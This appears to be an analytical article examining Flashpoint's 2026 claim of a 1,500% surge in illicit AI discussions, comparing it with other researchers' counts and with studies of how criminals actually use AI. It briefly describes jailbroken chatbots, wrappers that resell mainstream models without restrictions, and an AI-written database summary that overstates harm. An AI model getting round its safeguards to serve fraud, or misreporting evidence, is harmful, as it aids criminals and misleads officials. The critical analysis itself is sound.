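# Flashpoint's March 2026 report of a 1,500% rise in illicit AI discussions

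## What Flashpoint announced and the criminal markets it watches

On 11 March 2026 the threat intelligence company Flashpoint released its *2026 Global Threat Intelligence Report* (the March report), a yearly survey of cybercrime that covers 2025. Threat intelligence is information about who attacks computer systems, how, and against whom. Companies and governments buy it so that they can prepare. In the press release, Flashpoint (2026) made four main claims:

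- Illicit discussions of AI rose 1,500% in one month, from 362,000 mentions in November 2025 to more than 6 million in December.
- Infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and other personal data, infected more than 11.1 million machines in 2025 and produced 3.3 billion stolen credentials and cloud tokens.
- Disclosures of new software flaws rose 12%, and a third of the flaws had attack code that anyone could find.
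- Ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, rose 53%.

A credential is a secret, such as a password, that gives access to an account. Cloud tokens are credentials that programs present to online services in place of a password.

Flashpoint's AI figure counts illicit AI discussions, meaning posts in monitored sources that its queries match as linking AI with criminal activity. These posts are not attacks, and one person can write hundreds of them. The figure is easy to misread, partly because of how Flashpoint presented it. The body of the release refers to "discussions" and "mentions", but the heading above it refers to "illicit activity". *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity* (2026), an article in the trade publication Channel Insider, went further, describing a surge in "cybercrime activity".

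Josh Lefkowitz, Flashpoint's chief executive and co-founder, summed up the figures by saying that cybercrime "has reached a point of total convergence". He was making the strong claim that malware, identity theft and attacks on infrastructure, once separate lines of business, have merged into one fast-moving threat. Flashpoint named four "converging forces" behind this change.

Agentic AI, the first item on the list, means an AI model that works in a loop, choosing and taking actions with software tools towards a goal. According to Flashpoint, criminals are adopting such systems to run whole attack chains, the sequences of steps in an intrusion from choosing a target to taking data or money. The company's examples are researching targets, writing phishing messages (which trick people into giving up a password or opening malware), testing stolen logins and switching servers.

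The next force is stolen identity, as intruders now log in with somebody's real password instead of breaking in. Flashpoint also said that attackers are exploiting software flaws sooner after their discovery. Some of these were zero-day flaws, which attackers can use before a fix exists, and mass attacks on them began in as little as 24 hours after discovery. The last force is a change in extortion. Flashpoint said ransomware groups increasingly recruit the target's employees or use stolen logins, and some now demand money to keep stolen data private without encrypting the victim's files.

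### What is public and what is not

Readers have to fill out a form to download Flashpoint's full March report, the *2026 Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). The headline figures and the four forces are openly available in the press release and in a preview from the same day, *Navigating 2026's Converged Threats* (2026). The release says criminals had "rapidly accelerated adoption" of agentic AI, but the preview says they "are preparing to transition" to it.

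Many of the details are known only from the press. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*, the fullest account, gives the counts behind the percentages: 8,835 ransomware attacks in 2025 and 44,509 disclosed flaws, 466 of which Flashpoint confirmed attackers had used. It also reports 91,321 posts and discussions about recruiting insiders. Ian Gray, who runs Flashpoint's intelligence operations, told the outlet that the surge in discussion was a meaningful signal even though wide deployment had not yet arrived. His description is much more careful than the version most people will have seen. TechRadar's *'In 2026, cybercrime has reached a point of total convergence'*, for instance, says that criminals already use AI to run everything from reconnaissance to server changes without human control.

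None of this coverage independently confirms Flashpoint's report. The journalists worked from Flashpoint's data, and HSToday's *2026 Global Threat Intelligence Report Highlights Rise in Agentic AI Cybercrime* reprints the press release almost word for word.

On 13 August 2026, Flashpoint released an update for January to June 2026 (the midyear report). It also publishes monthly counts of posts that link AI with crime (the monthly AI reports). One criminal use of AI that it tracks there is KYC bypass, which means defeating the "know your customer" identity checks that banks and other services make on new users.

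### The company and its method

Flashpoint reports more than 800 customers. They include 20 of the largest financial institutions in North America, six of the seven largest technology companies in the world and more than 50 governments. It has over 100 analysts, who together cover more than 35 languages. Its main product is Ignite, a platform on which customers search the material Flashpoint collects and receive alerts. In a catalogue within its midyear report, *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), the company also offers databases of software flaws, monitoring of physical threats and staff on loan. Flashpoint employees will also contact criminals anonymously on a client's behalf, check whether stolen data is genuine, and buy it.

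Flashpoint has a commercial interest in how serious the threat looks. In the press release, Lefkowitz goes directly from the danger to the need for "primary-source intelligence", which Flashpoint sells.

The company calls its method Primary Source Collection. *Primary Source Collection (PSC)* (2025), Flashpoint's guide for buyers, describes a process that begins when a customer submits a question, perhaps about a particular criminal, region or type of fraud. Flashpoint then uses automated searches and its own analysts to look for places where the answer might be. To enter closed groups, the analysts use invented personas and computers that can't be traced to the company. They collect posts, screenshots, conversations and files. Software extracts text from the images, identifies names and other identifying details, and tags each item. The customer receives the result through Ignite, through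 a data connection or from an analyst.

Flashpoint advertises that it continuously extends its coverage to new communities as customers' priorities change, so its data differ from those of a survey with a fixed sample. This helps customers with urgent questions but complicates comparisons between months, because a count of posts can rise either because criminals are posting more or because Flashpoint is monitoring more communities.

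### Who sells what

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper sometimes works from the family computer. A teenager in the house downloads a game cheat that comes with an infostealer. The infostealer copies the passwords saved in the browser, including the one for the bookkeeper's work account. It also copies session cookies, which are small files that keep a user logged in. Anyone with a valid copy may get into the account without the password. The thief bundles all this into a file, known as a log, and sells it along with thousands of others.

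A buyer notices the employer's name in the log, tries the work login and gets into the company network. The buyer does not want to attack the company, so they sell the access to someone who does. The second buyer copies the client files, locks the originals with rented ransomware and demands payment. If the second buyer had only copied the files and threatened to publish them, this would have been extortion without encryption.

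At least four parties made money here, possibly without ever meeting. Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes the same trades in *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025). Developers rent out infostealers, and other sellers offer droppers, programs designed to get malware past a computer's defences. Some criminals probably specialise in extracting the useful parts of stolen logs. Rents can be low. LabHost, a platform that police disrupted in 2024, charged about $250 a month for ready-made phishing pages and had around 10,000 users.

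The person who sold the way into the employer's network is an initial access broker. Brokers set their prices by the victim's revenue, sector and country and by the kind of access on offer, and some auction it to the highest bidder. Europol notes that the same data may change hands several times, so several gangs can end up attacking one victim. The operators of the Medusa ransomware offer brokers between $100 and $1 million, according to *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory by the US government bodies CISA, FBI and HHS, updated in August 2026. Medusa's operators also offer brokers exclusive work, though most brokers seem happy to supply several groups at once.

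The rented ransomware in the example is ransomware-as-a-service. Developers supply the extortion software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. Flashpoint attributes more than 87% of the ransomware attacks of 2025 to such groups. According to Europol's 2026 assessment, *The evolving threat landscape*, affiliates may also get help with negotiating the ransom, laundering the money and hosting a "leak site", where the group publishes the data of victims who refuse to pay. Groups compete so strongly for affiliates that Qilin, a dominant group in 2025, lets them keep 80% to 85% of each ransom. Another group, DragonForce, will study the stolen files and draft call scripts and letters to frighten the victim, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the payment.

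Europol also describes closed groups, such as Cl0p, whose members write their own malware and carry out their own attacks. But the division of labour is common enough that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, warns that focusing on particular strains of ransomware can mislead, because the attacks depend on a whole supply chain.

### Where they trade

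These people find each other in the places that Flashpoint monitors. Many of these places, but by no means all, are on the dark web, which users reach through anonymising software such as Tor. Forums are discussion boards where newcomers learn techniques from tutorials, gangs recruit, and sellers advertise. When police closed the forums Cracked and Nulled in January 2025, Cracked had over four million users and more than 28 million posts, and Nulled was even bigger. Marketplaces are more like online shops. On some that sell stolen payment cards, buyers can search the stock and pay without dealing with the seller.

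Bargaining has increasingly moved to messaging apps, so Flashpoint collects from Telegram channels and Discord servers. A seller advertises on a forum and sends interested buyers to a private channel, where a subscription to infostealer logs costs from tens to hundreds of dollars. Flashpoint also watches some ordinary websites. In the AI section of the midyear report, it found offers of crime-trained AI tools mostly on messaging platforms such as Telegram, followed by the discussion site Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub and Pastebin, where anyone can post text for others to copy.

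Posts on these forums and markets are not always true, and many are written for reasons that have little to do with how much crime takes place. Forum members build a reputation through successful deals and good reviews, but also by posting often, and Europol found that many data sellers exaggerate their goods or advertise old leaks to attract attention. Traders also move together when a site closes. A dark web market called BlackOps opened in July 2025, shortly after several large competitors had shut down, and Europol recorded 41,942 listings there immediately and 63,979 by the end of November. Europol believes that users of the closed markets had moved to BlackOps, in which case much of that growth was existing trade that had changed sites.

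The most capable sellers, such as brokers offering a zero-day flaw or access to a large corporation, usually avoid public platforms and deal directly with ransomware groups, possibly for a share of what the buyer earns.

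## What the 1,500% figure counts

Flashpoint counted 362,000 illicit AI discussions in November 2025 and more than 6 million in December, about 16.6 times as many. That is a rise of roughly 1,560%, which Flashpoint rounded down to 1,500%. A 1,500% rise means sixteen times as many, because the increase is added to the original amount. The daily average rose from about 12,000 discussions to about 194,000.

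So the arithmetic is fine. It is much less clear what these posts were and why there were suddenly so many of them.

### Posts, people, offers and attacks

Suppose someone selling a chatbot that writes phishing messages uses software to post the same advertisement in 200 Telegram channels every hour throughout December. That produces 148,800 posts, about 40% of Flashpoint's total for November, from one seller advertising one product. If nobody buys the chatbot, or if it doesn't work, no attacks result.

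Crimes involving AI can also happen without any online discussion. A fraudster might use an AI model on a home computer to cheat fifty people and never post about it.

In the October 2026 edition of its monthly *AI Threat Report* (2026), Flashpoint warns readers about much of this. Sellers frequently repeat their advertisements across channels and platforms, so the number of posts is not the number of offers or people. It is also not the number of confirmed attacks. Flashpoint adds that its "monitoring queries also evolve" as the AI threat changes, so the counts for different months may come from different searches. These caveats probably apply just as much to the November and December 2025 figures, but Flashpoint left them out of the March press release.

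Some of the offers are also fake. Criminals sell imitations of ChatGPT under names like WormGPT and FraudGPT, and Flashpoint's *Fact vs. Fiction* (2025) notes that many of these are scams, though some do work. A large number of posts offering such chatbots may therefore reflect attempts to cheat other criminals. Sellers' claims of success may also be impossible to check. In October 2026, somebody advertised an agentic AI model called Nexus Code and claimed to have used it against real targets, but Flashpoint cautions that nobody has independently verified this.

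The count may also include posts that do not belong in it. Flashpoint collects from criminal forums, but also from Reddit, Mastodon and 4chan, where many people discuss the news. A post linking to an article on deepfake fraud contains many of the same words as an advertisement for deepfakes. For the midyear report, Flashpoint used natural language processing (software that analyses ordinary written language), which should separate the two better than a keyword search would. But in its public announcements, Flashpoint does not give its queries or an error rate, or say whether it produced the November and December figures the same way.

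Counting posts can still be useful. In the March release, Flashpoint contrasts its approach with reports that rely on surveys, data from customers' computers or investigations after an attack. It argues that watching criminal communities reveals new tools and tactics early, often before they are widely used. This argument is reasonable, but it implies that a surge in posts is at best a sign of attacks to come, which doesn't match a headline about a surge in "illicit activity".

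### Flashpoint's other counts

Flashpoint has published enough other figures to put the two months in context. The earliest cover the first five months of 2025 and appear in *AI and Threat Intelligence*, its guide for companies. The later ones are in the midyear report and the monthly AI reports.

| Period | Posts | Average per month | Flashpoint's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | over 2.5 million | about 500,000 | "AI-related posts" in illicit sources |
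| November 2025 | 362,000 | 362,000 | AI-related illicit "discussions" or "mentions" |
| December 2025 | more than 6 million | more than 6 million | the same as for November |
| January to June 2026 | over 22 million | about 3.7 million | posts discussing or advertising AI for crime |
| September 2026 | 8,837,186 | 8,837,186 | posts discussing AI in the context of illicit activity |
| October 2026 | 17,412,884 | 17,412,884 | the same as for September |

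November 2025 seems to have been a quiet month, with a count about 28% below the average for January to May. If Flashpoint had compared December with that average, the rise would have been about 1,100%. That is still very large, but using a single low month as the baseline made the headline figure bigger.

The count then fell, and the monthly average for the first half of 2026 was nearly 40% below December's total. When Flashpoint announced the 22 million posts in August, it presented them as evidence that criminals were putting AI to use "at unprecedented scale". The announcement did not mention that the monthly average was lower than December's total.

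However, the count remained well above its starting level. An average month in early 2026 had ten times as many posts as November 2025, and about seven times as many as an average month in early 2025. The comparison with early 2025 is probably the most useful in the series because it compares one period of five months with another of six. If the measures are comparable, posts linking AI with crime did multiply within about a year.

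By September 2026 the count had passed its December 2025 level, and in October it nearly doubled. October added about 8.6 million posts, more than the 5.6 million added in December. But because October started from a much higher base, its percentage increase was much smaller, at 97% compared with 1,500%.

The series has no totals for June to October 2025, or for July and August 2026. The 2026 gap is odd because the October edition counts KYC bypass posts for both missing months. Without their totals, it's impossible to tell whether the count rose gradually from its first-half average or jumped in September. October was still the latest month on Flashpoint's page on 20 November 2026, and Flashpoint has not published a November figure so far.

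TechRadar's *AI-generated threats are hitting businesses harder than ever*, online by late May 2026, describes a Flashpoint report on more than 2.3 million discussions of using AI for illicit activity. TechRadar doesn't name the period, but the number most likely comes from an earlier monthly report, so it may fill one of the gaps in the monthly counts. If it covers one month between January and May, the other five months of the half-year must have averaged nearly 4 million posts, so the count would have varied a good deal within the half-year that Flashpoint reported as a single total.

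### Whether the counts are comparable

These comparisons assume that Flashpoint counted the same thing each time, which it may not have done. In the 2025 guide, Flashpoint listed jailbreak prompts (which trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules), advertisements for deepfake services, phishing kits and custom language models as examples of "AI-related posts". These examples sound close to the later definitions, but Flashpoint does not say that it used the same queries. Flashpoint also gives a slightly different total, more than 2.6 million, on the guide's download page.

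The March release uses "discussions" and "mentions" interchangeably, though they could be different units. A single post that names three criminal chatbots might count as three mentions.

Flashpoint also described its 22 million posts from early 2026 in two ways. The midyear report describes them as posts "discussing or advertising AI for criminal-related activities", while the press release for that report calls them "illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits". Flashpoint's *Navigating AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), a blog post from the same day, uses both descriptions. The toolkit description is narrower, because someone who asks how to make ChatGPT write a phishing email is discussing AI for crime but not a criminal AI toolkit. Since the number is the same for both, at least one description must be imprecise.

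The biggest discrepancy is in the figures for 2025. Help Net Security reported that Flashpoint had tracked over 1.5 billion illicit discussions referencing AI during the year, and in the same paragraph gave counts for November and December. The annual and monthly figures cannot measure the same thing. The outlet also reported that activity peaked in December, and twelve months at that level would total only about 72 million discussions, less than a twentieth of 1.5 billion.

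A typing error by the journalist can't explain this, because Flashpoint's *Inside the 2026 Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026), a blog post from May, also refers to more than 1.5 billion "mentions of AI in illicit communities" in 2025. This wording suggests a much broader count, perhaps of every mention of AI everywhere Flashpoint monitors. Such a count would include a forum member's question about which chatbot is best for homework. Flashpoint may also have counted each appearance of a term instead of each post. Flashpoint does not explain in the blog post how the number relates to the 6 million.

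If the broad reading is correct, the 1.5 billion figure works out at about 125 million mentions of AI in an average month. The 362,000 illicit discussions in November equal 0.3% of that, and the 6 million in December equal about 5%. Flashpoint would then be picking a small number of criminal posts out of a huge amount of other talk about AI, so the count could be very sensitive to how it defines an illicit discussion. If Flashpoint had revised its queries in December so that they matched one more in every twenty mentions, the count would have grown by over 6 million, more than the entire rise, without anybody posting anything new. There is no evidence that this happened, and mentions may not correspond exactly to posts.

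### The surge of October 2026

Flashpoint did not publish a breakdown of the December 2025 jump by platform or type of post. It published a partial breakdown for October 2026, which gives some idea of what a surge can consist of.

The total rose by 8,575,698 posts between September and October. Over the same month, posts that Flashpoint classed as advertisements for AI services on Telegram rose by 7,319,216, from 6,309,872 to 13,629,088. If the total includes these Telegram posts, as seems likely, they account for about 85% of the rise. Every other platform had far fewer posts. Signal, another messaging app, had 27,448, and GitHub Gist, where programmers share snippets of code, had 20,381. Reddit had 10,339 and Pastebin had 5,681.

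Flashpoint acknowledges that repeated advertisements can make up a substantial part of the volume. In its midyear report, it had already described "high-density spamming" on Telegram and other platforms. About fifty sellers like the one imagined above, each posting in 200 channels every hour, would be enough to generate all of October's increase on Telegram.

The counts of posts about KYC bypass, the use of AI to defeat identity checks, support the same conclusion. These posts fell by 11%, from 1,171,914 to 1,038,118, while the total nearly doubled, so their share dropped from 13% to 6%. If criminals in general had become twice as interested in AI, posts about such a major use of it would probably have increased too. It seems more likely that a particular kind of advertisement multiplied, or that Flashpoint changed what it collected. This evidence is far from conclusive, since KYC bypass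 posts had roughly tripled between July and September and perhaps could not keep growing at that rate.

Repeated advertising on Telegram probably doesn't explain the whole rise, either. Without the Telegram advertisements, the number of posts still rose 50% in a month, from about 2.5 million in September to 3.8 million in October. Flashpoint doesn't say where these posts came from.

### Possible causes of the December jump

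Flashpoint has interpreted the December figure in three ways but has not explained why the change came in that month. The March release describes the figure as a sign of a rapid shift from experimentation to "operationalized malicious AI frameworks", and elsewhere as a shift from "criminal curiosity" to "active development". In the preview published that day, Flashpoint quotes Ian Gray, who read it as a sign of "increased interest" in developing such frameworks. All three readings rest on the same two numbers, although being interested in a tool, building it and using it are different things.

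There are at least four possible causes, and more than one of them may have been at work.

Criminals may really have become more interested in AI. A new model, an effective jailbreak or news of a successful attack could start thousands of conversations, and the high counts in the following months fit a lasting change in behaviour. Still, a sixteenfold rise in one month is hard to explain this way. If each person had kept posting at the same rate, sixteen times as many people would have had to discuss AI crime in December as in November. Counting the people who posted would help test this explanation. Real interest should bring in many new people, appear across different platforms and languages, and produce questions and replies as well as advertisements. Flashpoint already has some of this information, because its October chart for Telegram separates posts selling AI services from posts by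 people looking to buy them.

Repeated advertising could easily produce a jump of this size. Thirty-eight of the imagined sellers could have produced the whole December increase. To test this, Flashpoint could count near-identical posts as one and see how much of the rise remains. It could also report what share of the posts came from the hundred most active accounts. The midyear report charts advertisements separately from all mentions of AI with crime, so Flashpoint should be able to do the same for the end of 2025.

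Flashpoint may also have added new sources in December, and a few busy Telegram channels could make a visible difference. A newly added channel might bring years of old messages, and if Flashpoint dated posts by when it collected them, they would all be counted in a single month. According to TechRadar, Flashpoint had noticed a spike in mentions of VeniceAI, a service with looser safeguards than ChatGPT, and the main reason was that people had set up new Reddit and Discord communities devoted to it. The count would have looked the same if those communities had existed for years and Flashpoint had only just found them. A fair comparison would include only the sources that Flashpoint monitored throughout both months. If the number of posts Flashpoint collected on all subjects also jumped in December, wider collection would be the natural explanation.

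The last possibility is that Flashpoint changed its queries. It has good reason to update them regularly, since criminals invent new slang and new AI products appear, and a search written in January would miss many of these terms by December. But a better query usually finds more posts, which raises the count even if nothing else has changed. This would be the easiest cause to rule out, because Flashpoint keeps what it collects and could run the December query on November's posts. If that search found several million posts, the change in queries would explain most of the 1,500% rise.

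The later figures help a little in choosing between these explanations. A short burst of advertising would probably have faded by spring, but the average for the first half of 2026 was still ten times November's count. That pattern fits better with wider queries, a larger set of sources or lasting growth in the trade, which might include a permanently higher level of spam. The October 2026 figures are good evidence that advertisements on a single platform can add millions of posts within weeks. New interest among criminals probably accounted for some of the December jump, but it would be surprising if it accounted for most of it.

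Flashpoint argued in its 2026 midyear report that criminals increasingly run AI models on their own machines, so they have less need to ask for help or buy services on public forums. If this is right, AI crime could grow while the number of posts falls, even though Flashpoint treats a rise in posts as a sign that criminals are adopting AI. Both could be true of different people, for example if experienced criminals go quiet while sellers advertise to beginners. But the total doesn't separate these groups, so it is a poor measure of how much criminals use AI.

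### How the claim changed in retelling

The most widely repeated version of the claim is stronger than anything Flashpoint measured. The shift began in Flashpoint's own headline, which refers to "activity" rather than discussions. The preview from the same day goes a little further. In its list of key findings, Flashpoint writes that AI-related illicit activity "skyrocketed by 1,500% in a single month", but the explanation further down is again about discussions.

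Journalists then did much the same thing. *AI-Powered Cybercrime Surges 1,500%, Report Finds* (Channel Insider, 2026) correctly applies the figure to "underground conversations" in its text, but its headline applies it to cybercrime, and many people will have read only the headline. TechRadar's article also kept the word "discussions", but its headline was about research claiming that AI attacks "are taking over".

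GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, is among those that cite the figure accurately, as a rise in discussions of using AI for malicious purposes. That description is only a few words longer than "AI-powered cybercrime", so the need for a short headline is a weak excuse for using the inaccurate phrase.

Something similar happened to the midyear figure in August. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports the 22 million as posts, but its headline is about what criminals do every day. The outlet was closely following Flashpoint's press release, which claimed that AI-driven attacks had moved "from experimentation to operational deployment". Even a very large count of posts cannot establish that attacks have changed in this way.

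The claim changed most in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body. The database collects news reports about AI and sorts them into incidents, where AI has done harm, and hazards, where it might. Its entry on Flashpoint's report, *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware*, presents the 1,500% rise in illicit AI discussions as a surge in "AI-enabled cybercrime". The entry's summary is labelled as written by an AI system. According to the summary, agentic AI systems have been carrying out credential theft and ransomware attacks autonomously and on a large scale, and have caused significant harm to people and organisations around the world.

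The monitor classifies all this as an incident. Its AI-generated justification is that the article it analysed "documents ongoing harm" and does more than warn of a future danger. But the 1,500% figure does not measure harm. Infostealers and ransomware certainly harmed people in 2025, but Flashpoint's release has no figure for how many of those infections or attacks involved AI.

The page has a notice against presenting the information as the official view of the OECD or its members. But anyone who counts the incidents in the database will include this one, and a researcher or official who finds the entry may well mistake it for a record of attacks.

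## What criminals say about AI

Most of the posts in Flashpoint's recent counts are advertisements, many of them for access to AI that legitimate companies built. Criminals also discuss AI among themselves. They ask for help, look for staff, argue about the news and complain that chatbots are ruining their forums.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

The most famous chatbot for criminals is WormGPT. Its creator closed it in August 2023, after less than half a year, but other sellers kept using the name. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, reports that the later versions share no code with the original. They are often wrappers, programs that send the customer's request to someone else's model, such as Grok, and return the answer under a new brand name.

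Ciancaglini and Sancho reached a similar conclusion in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, written for the security company Trend Micro. At the end of 2025 they found no homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. A service called Xanthorox charges $300 a month for what it claims is an uncensored model on its own servers, but the researchers' tests suggested it secretly relies on mainstream models from companies like Google. KawaiiGPT, which is free, uses DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. One website using the WormGPT name says it has raised over $3 million from 147 investors to build a model without restrictions, a claim the researchers doubt. Training a competitive model is extremely expensive, so it makes much more sense for criminals to exploit an existing one.

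In its white paper *Weaponized AI*, the Singapore-based security company Group-IB says it believes criminals are moving to their own proprietary models. It identified at least three active sellers, who charge $30 to $200 a month and have more than 1,000 users between them. Trend Micro's account is more convincing on this point because its researchers examined one of the products closely and found that the seller's claims were probably false. Group-IB's customer figure is still useful because it suggests the market is small compared with the millions of posts in Flashpoint's counts.

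A wrapper can still do harm. If the model behind it writes good English, so does the wrapper, and most phishing messages need little more. Rapid7 found that buyers of FraudGPT, on sale since mid-2023, mainly use it for fake login pages, phishing messages and scam scripts. Rapid7 dismisses many smaller brands as "scam-of-the-month" services, but accepts that some do provide uncensored answers. A wrapper's main weakness is that it depends on a company that can close the account.

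Other sellers add AI to existing products. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, includes an April 2026 advertisement for Cobalt Strike, an established tool for controlling computers after a break-in, with a new connection to Anthropic's model Claude. Sophos' researchers thought the connection mostly added convenience. They also found Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for stolen corporate data whose operators claim to use machine learning to separate valuable files from junk. Sophos did not verify any of these sellers' claims. Even Nexus Code, the agentic product in Flashpoint's October report, is supposedly built on Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model.

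### Stolen accounts and requests for help

Many criminals buy access to ordinary chatbots instead of using chatbots made for crime. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official who now works for the security company Halcyon, told a conference in June 2026 that stolen and jailbroken AI services made up most of what her team found on sale. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* that prices started at ten cents for a stolen ChatGPT account.

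Sellers also offer stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use an AI service at the key owner's expense. A criminal with a stolen key gets a capable model, and the provider sees the victim's name instead of the criminal's. Rapid7 thinks this trade deserves more attention, partly because a company's AI account may also contain source code, legal drafts and customer data. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. Bitsight also reported a 67% rise in talk about AI agents.

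There seems to be real demand for this access, but the buyers often don't know what to do with it. Sophos found forum members asking each other about basic setup and practical criminal uses, and new channels for these questions kept appearing. Since January 2026 it has also seen more offers to hire or partner with AI specialists. Recruiters who used to look for programmers or people skilled at deception now advertise for prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models. One seller of an AI tool offered $50 to members who built and shared useful programs.

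The advertised uses go well beyond phishing emails. Kaiser described an AI call centre that supports 25 languages and adds office background noise to reassure the victim. Its sellers claim to have trained it on over 150,000 calls. Sophos saw similar voice bots with positive reviews, but judged that only a limited number of criminals had adopted generative AI to deceive people.

### Deepfakes for identity checks

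A bank that opens accounts online may ask a new customer for a photo of an identity document and a live video of their face. A criminal who passes this "know your customer" (KYC) check under another name gets an account for laundering money or receiving the proceeds of scams. Sellers of KYC bypass offer face swaps, cloned voices and forged documents, and sometimes handle the entire sign-up. Group-IB found "synthetic identity kits" for as little as $5, and Trend Micro found services with tutorials and customer support.

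Flashpoint counted 394,567 KYC bypass posts in July 2026, 751,644 in August, almost 1.2 million in September and just over a million in October. The posts were concentrated in Telegram channels that advertise such methods, so the problem of repeated advertisements applies here too.

Group-IB's count is much smaller, at a little over 300 dark web posts referring to "deepfake" and "KYC" between 2022 and September 2025. Flashpoint would have counted that many in about thirteen minutes at October's rate. The periods don't overlap, and the trade may have grown a lot between them, but growth alone can hardly explain such a difference. Group-IB also reported a 52% increase in unique usernames in 2025. This is a better sign of growing interest than a count of posts, although one person can have several usernames.

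Neither company measured how often the methods work. Kaiser showed the conference a tool whose sellers claim a 92% success rate against identity checks. That number is advertising, but she also said that criminals were looking for pirated copies, which suggests they think the tool is useful.

### Why the counts disagree

Group-IB counted 23,621 first posts and 298,231 replies about AI abuse on dark web forums in all of 2025. That total of about 322,000 is lower than Flashpoint's count for November 2025 alone, which was a quiet month. Group-IB also found that interest peaked in 2023, with over 300,000 replies, when people were discussing ChatGPT and the newly released GPT-4. But in Flashpoint's figures, the big increase came at the end of 2025.

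Halcyon's team looked at 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets. It counted 38 posts mentioning AI tools in December, when Flashpoint counted more than 6 million, and 1,486 in February. That is a rise of over 3,800%, compared with Flashpoint's 1,500%, but it is based on far fewer posts.

*All the Pieces Matter!*, an academic study by Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), searched nine boards about fraud and hacking on Dread, a dark web forum modelled on Reddit. It found 1,102 posts and comments mentioning AI between 2018 and January 2026, only 0.30% of everything on those boards.

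| Source | Where it looked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | Telegram, forums, Reddit, GitHub and others | posts linking AI with crime | 362,000 in November 2025, over 6 million in December |
| Group-IB | dark web forums | first posts and replies about AI abuse | about 322,000 in 2025 |
| Halcyon, reported by Muncaster | 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums, 5 markets | posts mentioning AI tools | 38 in December, 1,486 in February |
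| Sundriyal and colleagues | nine boards on Dread | posts and comments with any of 32 AI terms | 1,102 in eight years |

Telegram probably explains much of the difference in size. A seller on a forum usually opens one thread, and interested members reply there. Group-IB would count that as one first post and perhaps a dozen replies. The seller imagined earlier, who posts in 200 Telegram channels every hour, adds 4,800 posts a day to a count that includes those channels. But Halcyon's count includes Telegram and is still small. The total also depends on which channels a company watches and which posts it accepts.

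The choice of keywords affects both how many posts a search counts and how that count changes over time. A seller who offers "face verification for any exchange" is advertising KYC bypass, but a search for "deepfake" and "KYC" would miss the post. Other searches are too broad. NordLayer, which sells network security, counted any dark web post that mentioned ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude AI, Gemini AI or Copilot AI, and found that interest kept rising with each release. Its count partly measures how often AI companies release products.

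The trends may therefore be compatible. Forum conversation about AI could have peaked in 2023, when the topic was new, while advertising on Telegram took off two years later. In that case, most of the recent growth would be in advertising.

### The Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde study

Counting posts reveals little about whether AI is useful to the people who write them. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) tried to find out by reading discussions in CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, collected over more than 15 years.

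The researchers searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt", "model" and "machine learning", and found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. They removed every thread that began before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, which left 97,895. A topic model, software that groups texts with similar content, sorted these into 122 topics. Only 11 were about AI, and none of those had more than 100 new threads in a month. These counts understate the discussion, because the software leaves out threads that don't fit any group. When the researchers tested it on six boards dedicated to AI, it left out 43.7% of the threads.

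Two researchers then read 3,203 threads. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across the topics. An AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about vibe coding, which means getting AI to write software from plain-language instructions. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About 80% of the posts the AI model chose were relevant, but alone they would have been very misleading because nearly all were about coding. The random samples showed that other uses were much more common. Flashpoint also selects posts with language software, which could have the same problem, since a filter mostly finds what its designers thought to look for.

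#### Findings by type of crime

AI was most useful in schemes that earned very little per attempt and so already relied on automation. Forum members used it to fill websites with articles and collect advertising money, or to produce e-books on fashionable subjects. A typical scheme might bring in a few hundred dollars a week, and usually still required a lot of copying, pasting and editing. Many members complained that their income was falling because people now ask chatbots or read Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites, and they responded by using AI to publish even more.

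Romance scammers had also adopted AI, and so had people who pose as someone else to sell sexual images and conversation. Some used it to talk to more victims at once. Others used it to make personal photographs and voice messages for a few victims who paid well. One member claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice and occasionally hold live video calls with a deepfaked face. But customers had become more suspicious, and some scammers thought they were losing victims to chatbots that offered romance directly. A few argued that a real person could now charge more.

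Members said much less about deepfake fraud against companies. They mostly discussed news reports of it, and the researchers suspect that more professional groups carry it out. Some sellers offered fake nude images of real women, at $1 each in 2023, and the researchers consider this kind of harassment a more urgent concern than traditional cybercrime.

Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI to run ransomware, networks of infected computers or attacks that flood websites with traffic. They also found no market for AI services that set up servers or move stolen money. Of their findings, these conflict most directly with the Flashpoint report that gave the 1,500% figure, because that report was about criminals automating whole attacks with agentic AI.

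#### Findings by level of skill

People who could already program said AI saved them time on routine code, much as it does in ordinary software jobs, and many of their examples came from legitimate work or hobbies. Beginners benefited much less because they could not spot the model's mistakes and could already get ready-made attack scripts cheaply or for free. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with DeepSeek's help, another joked that such work would make a security analyst's job very easy. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware.

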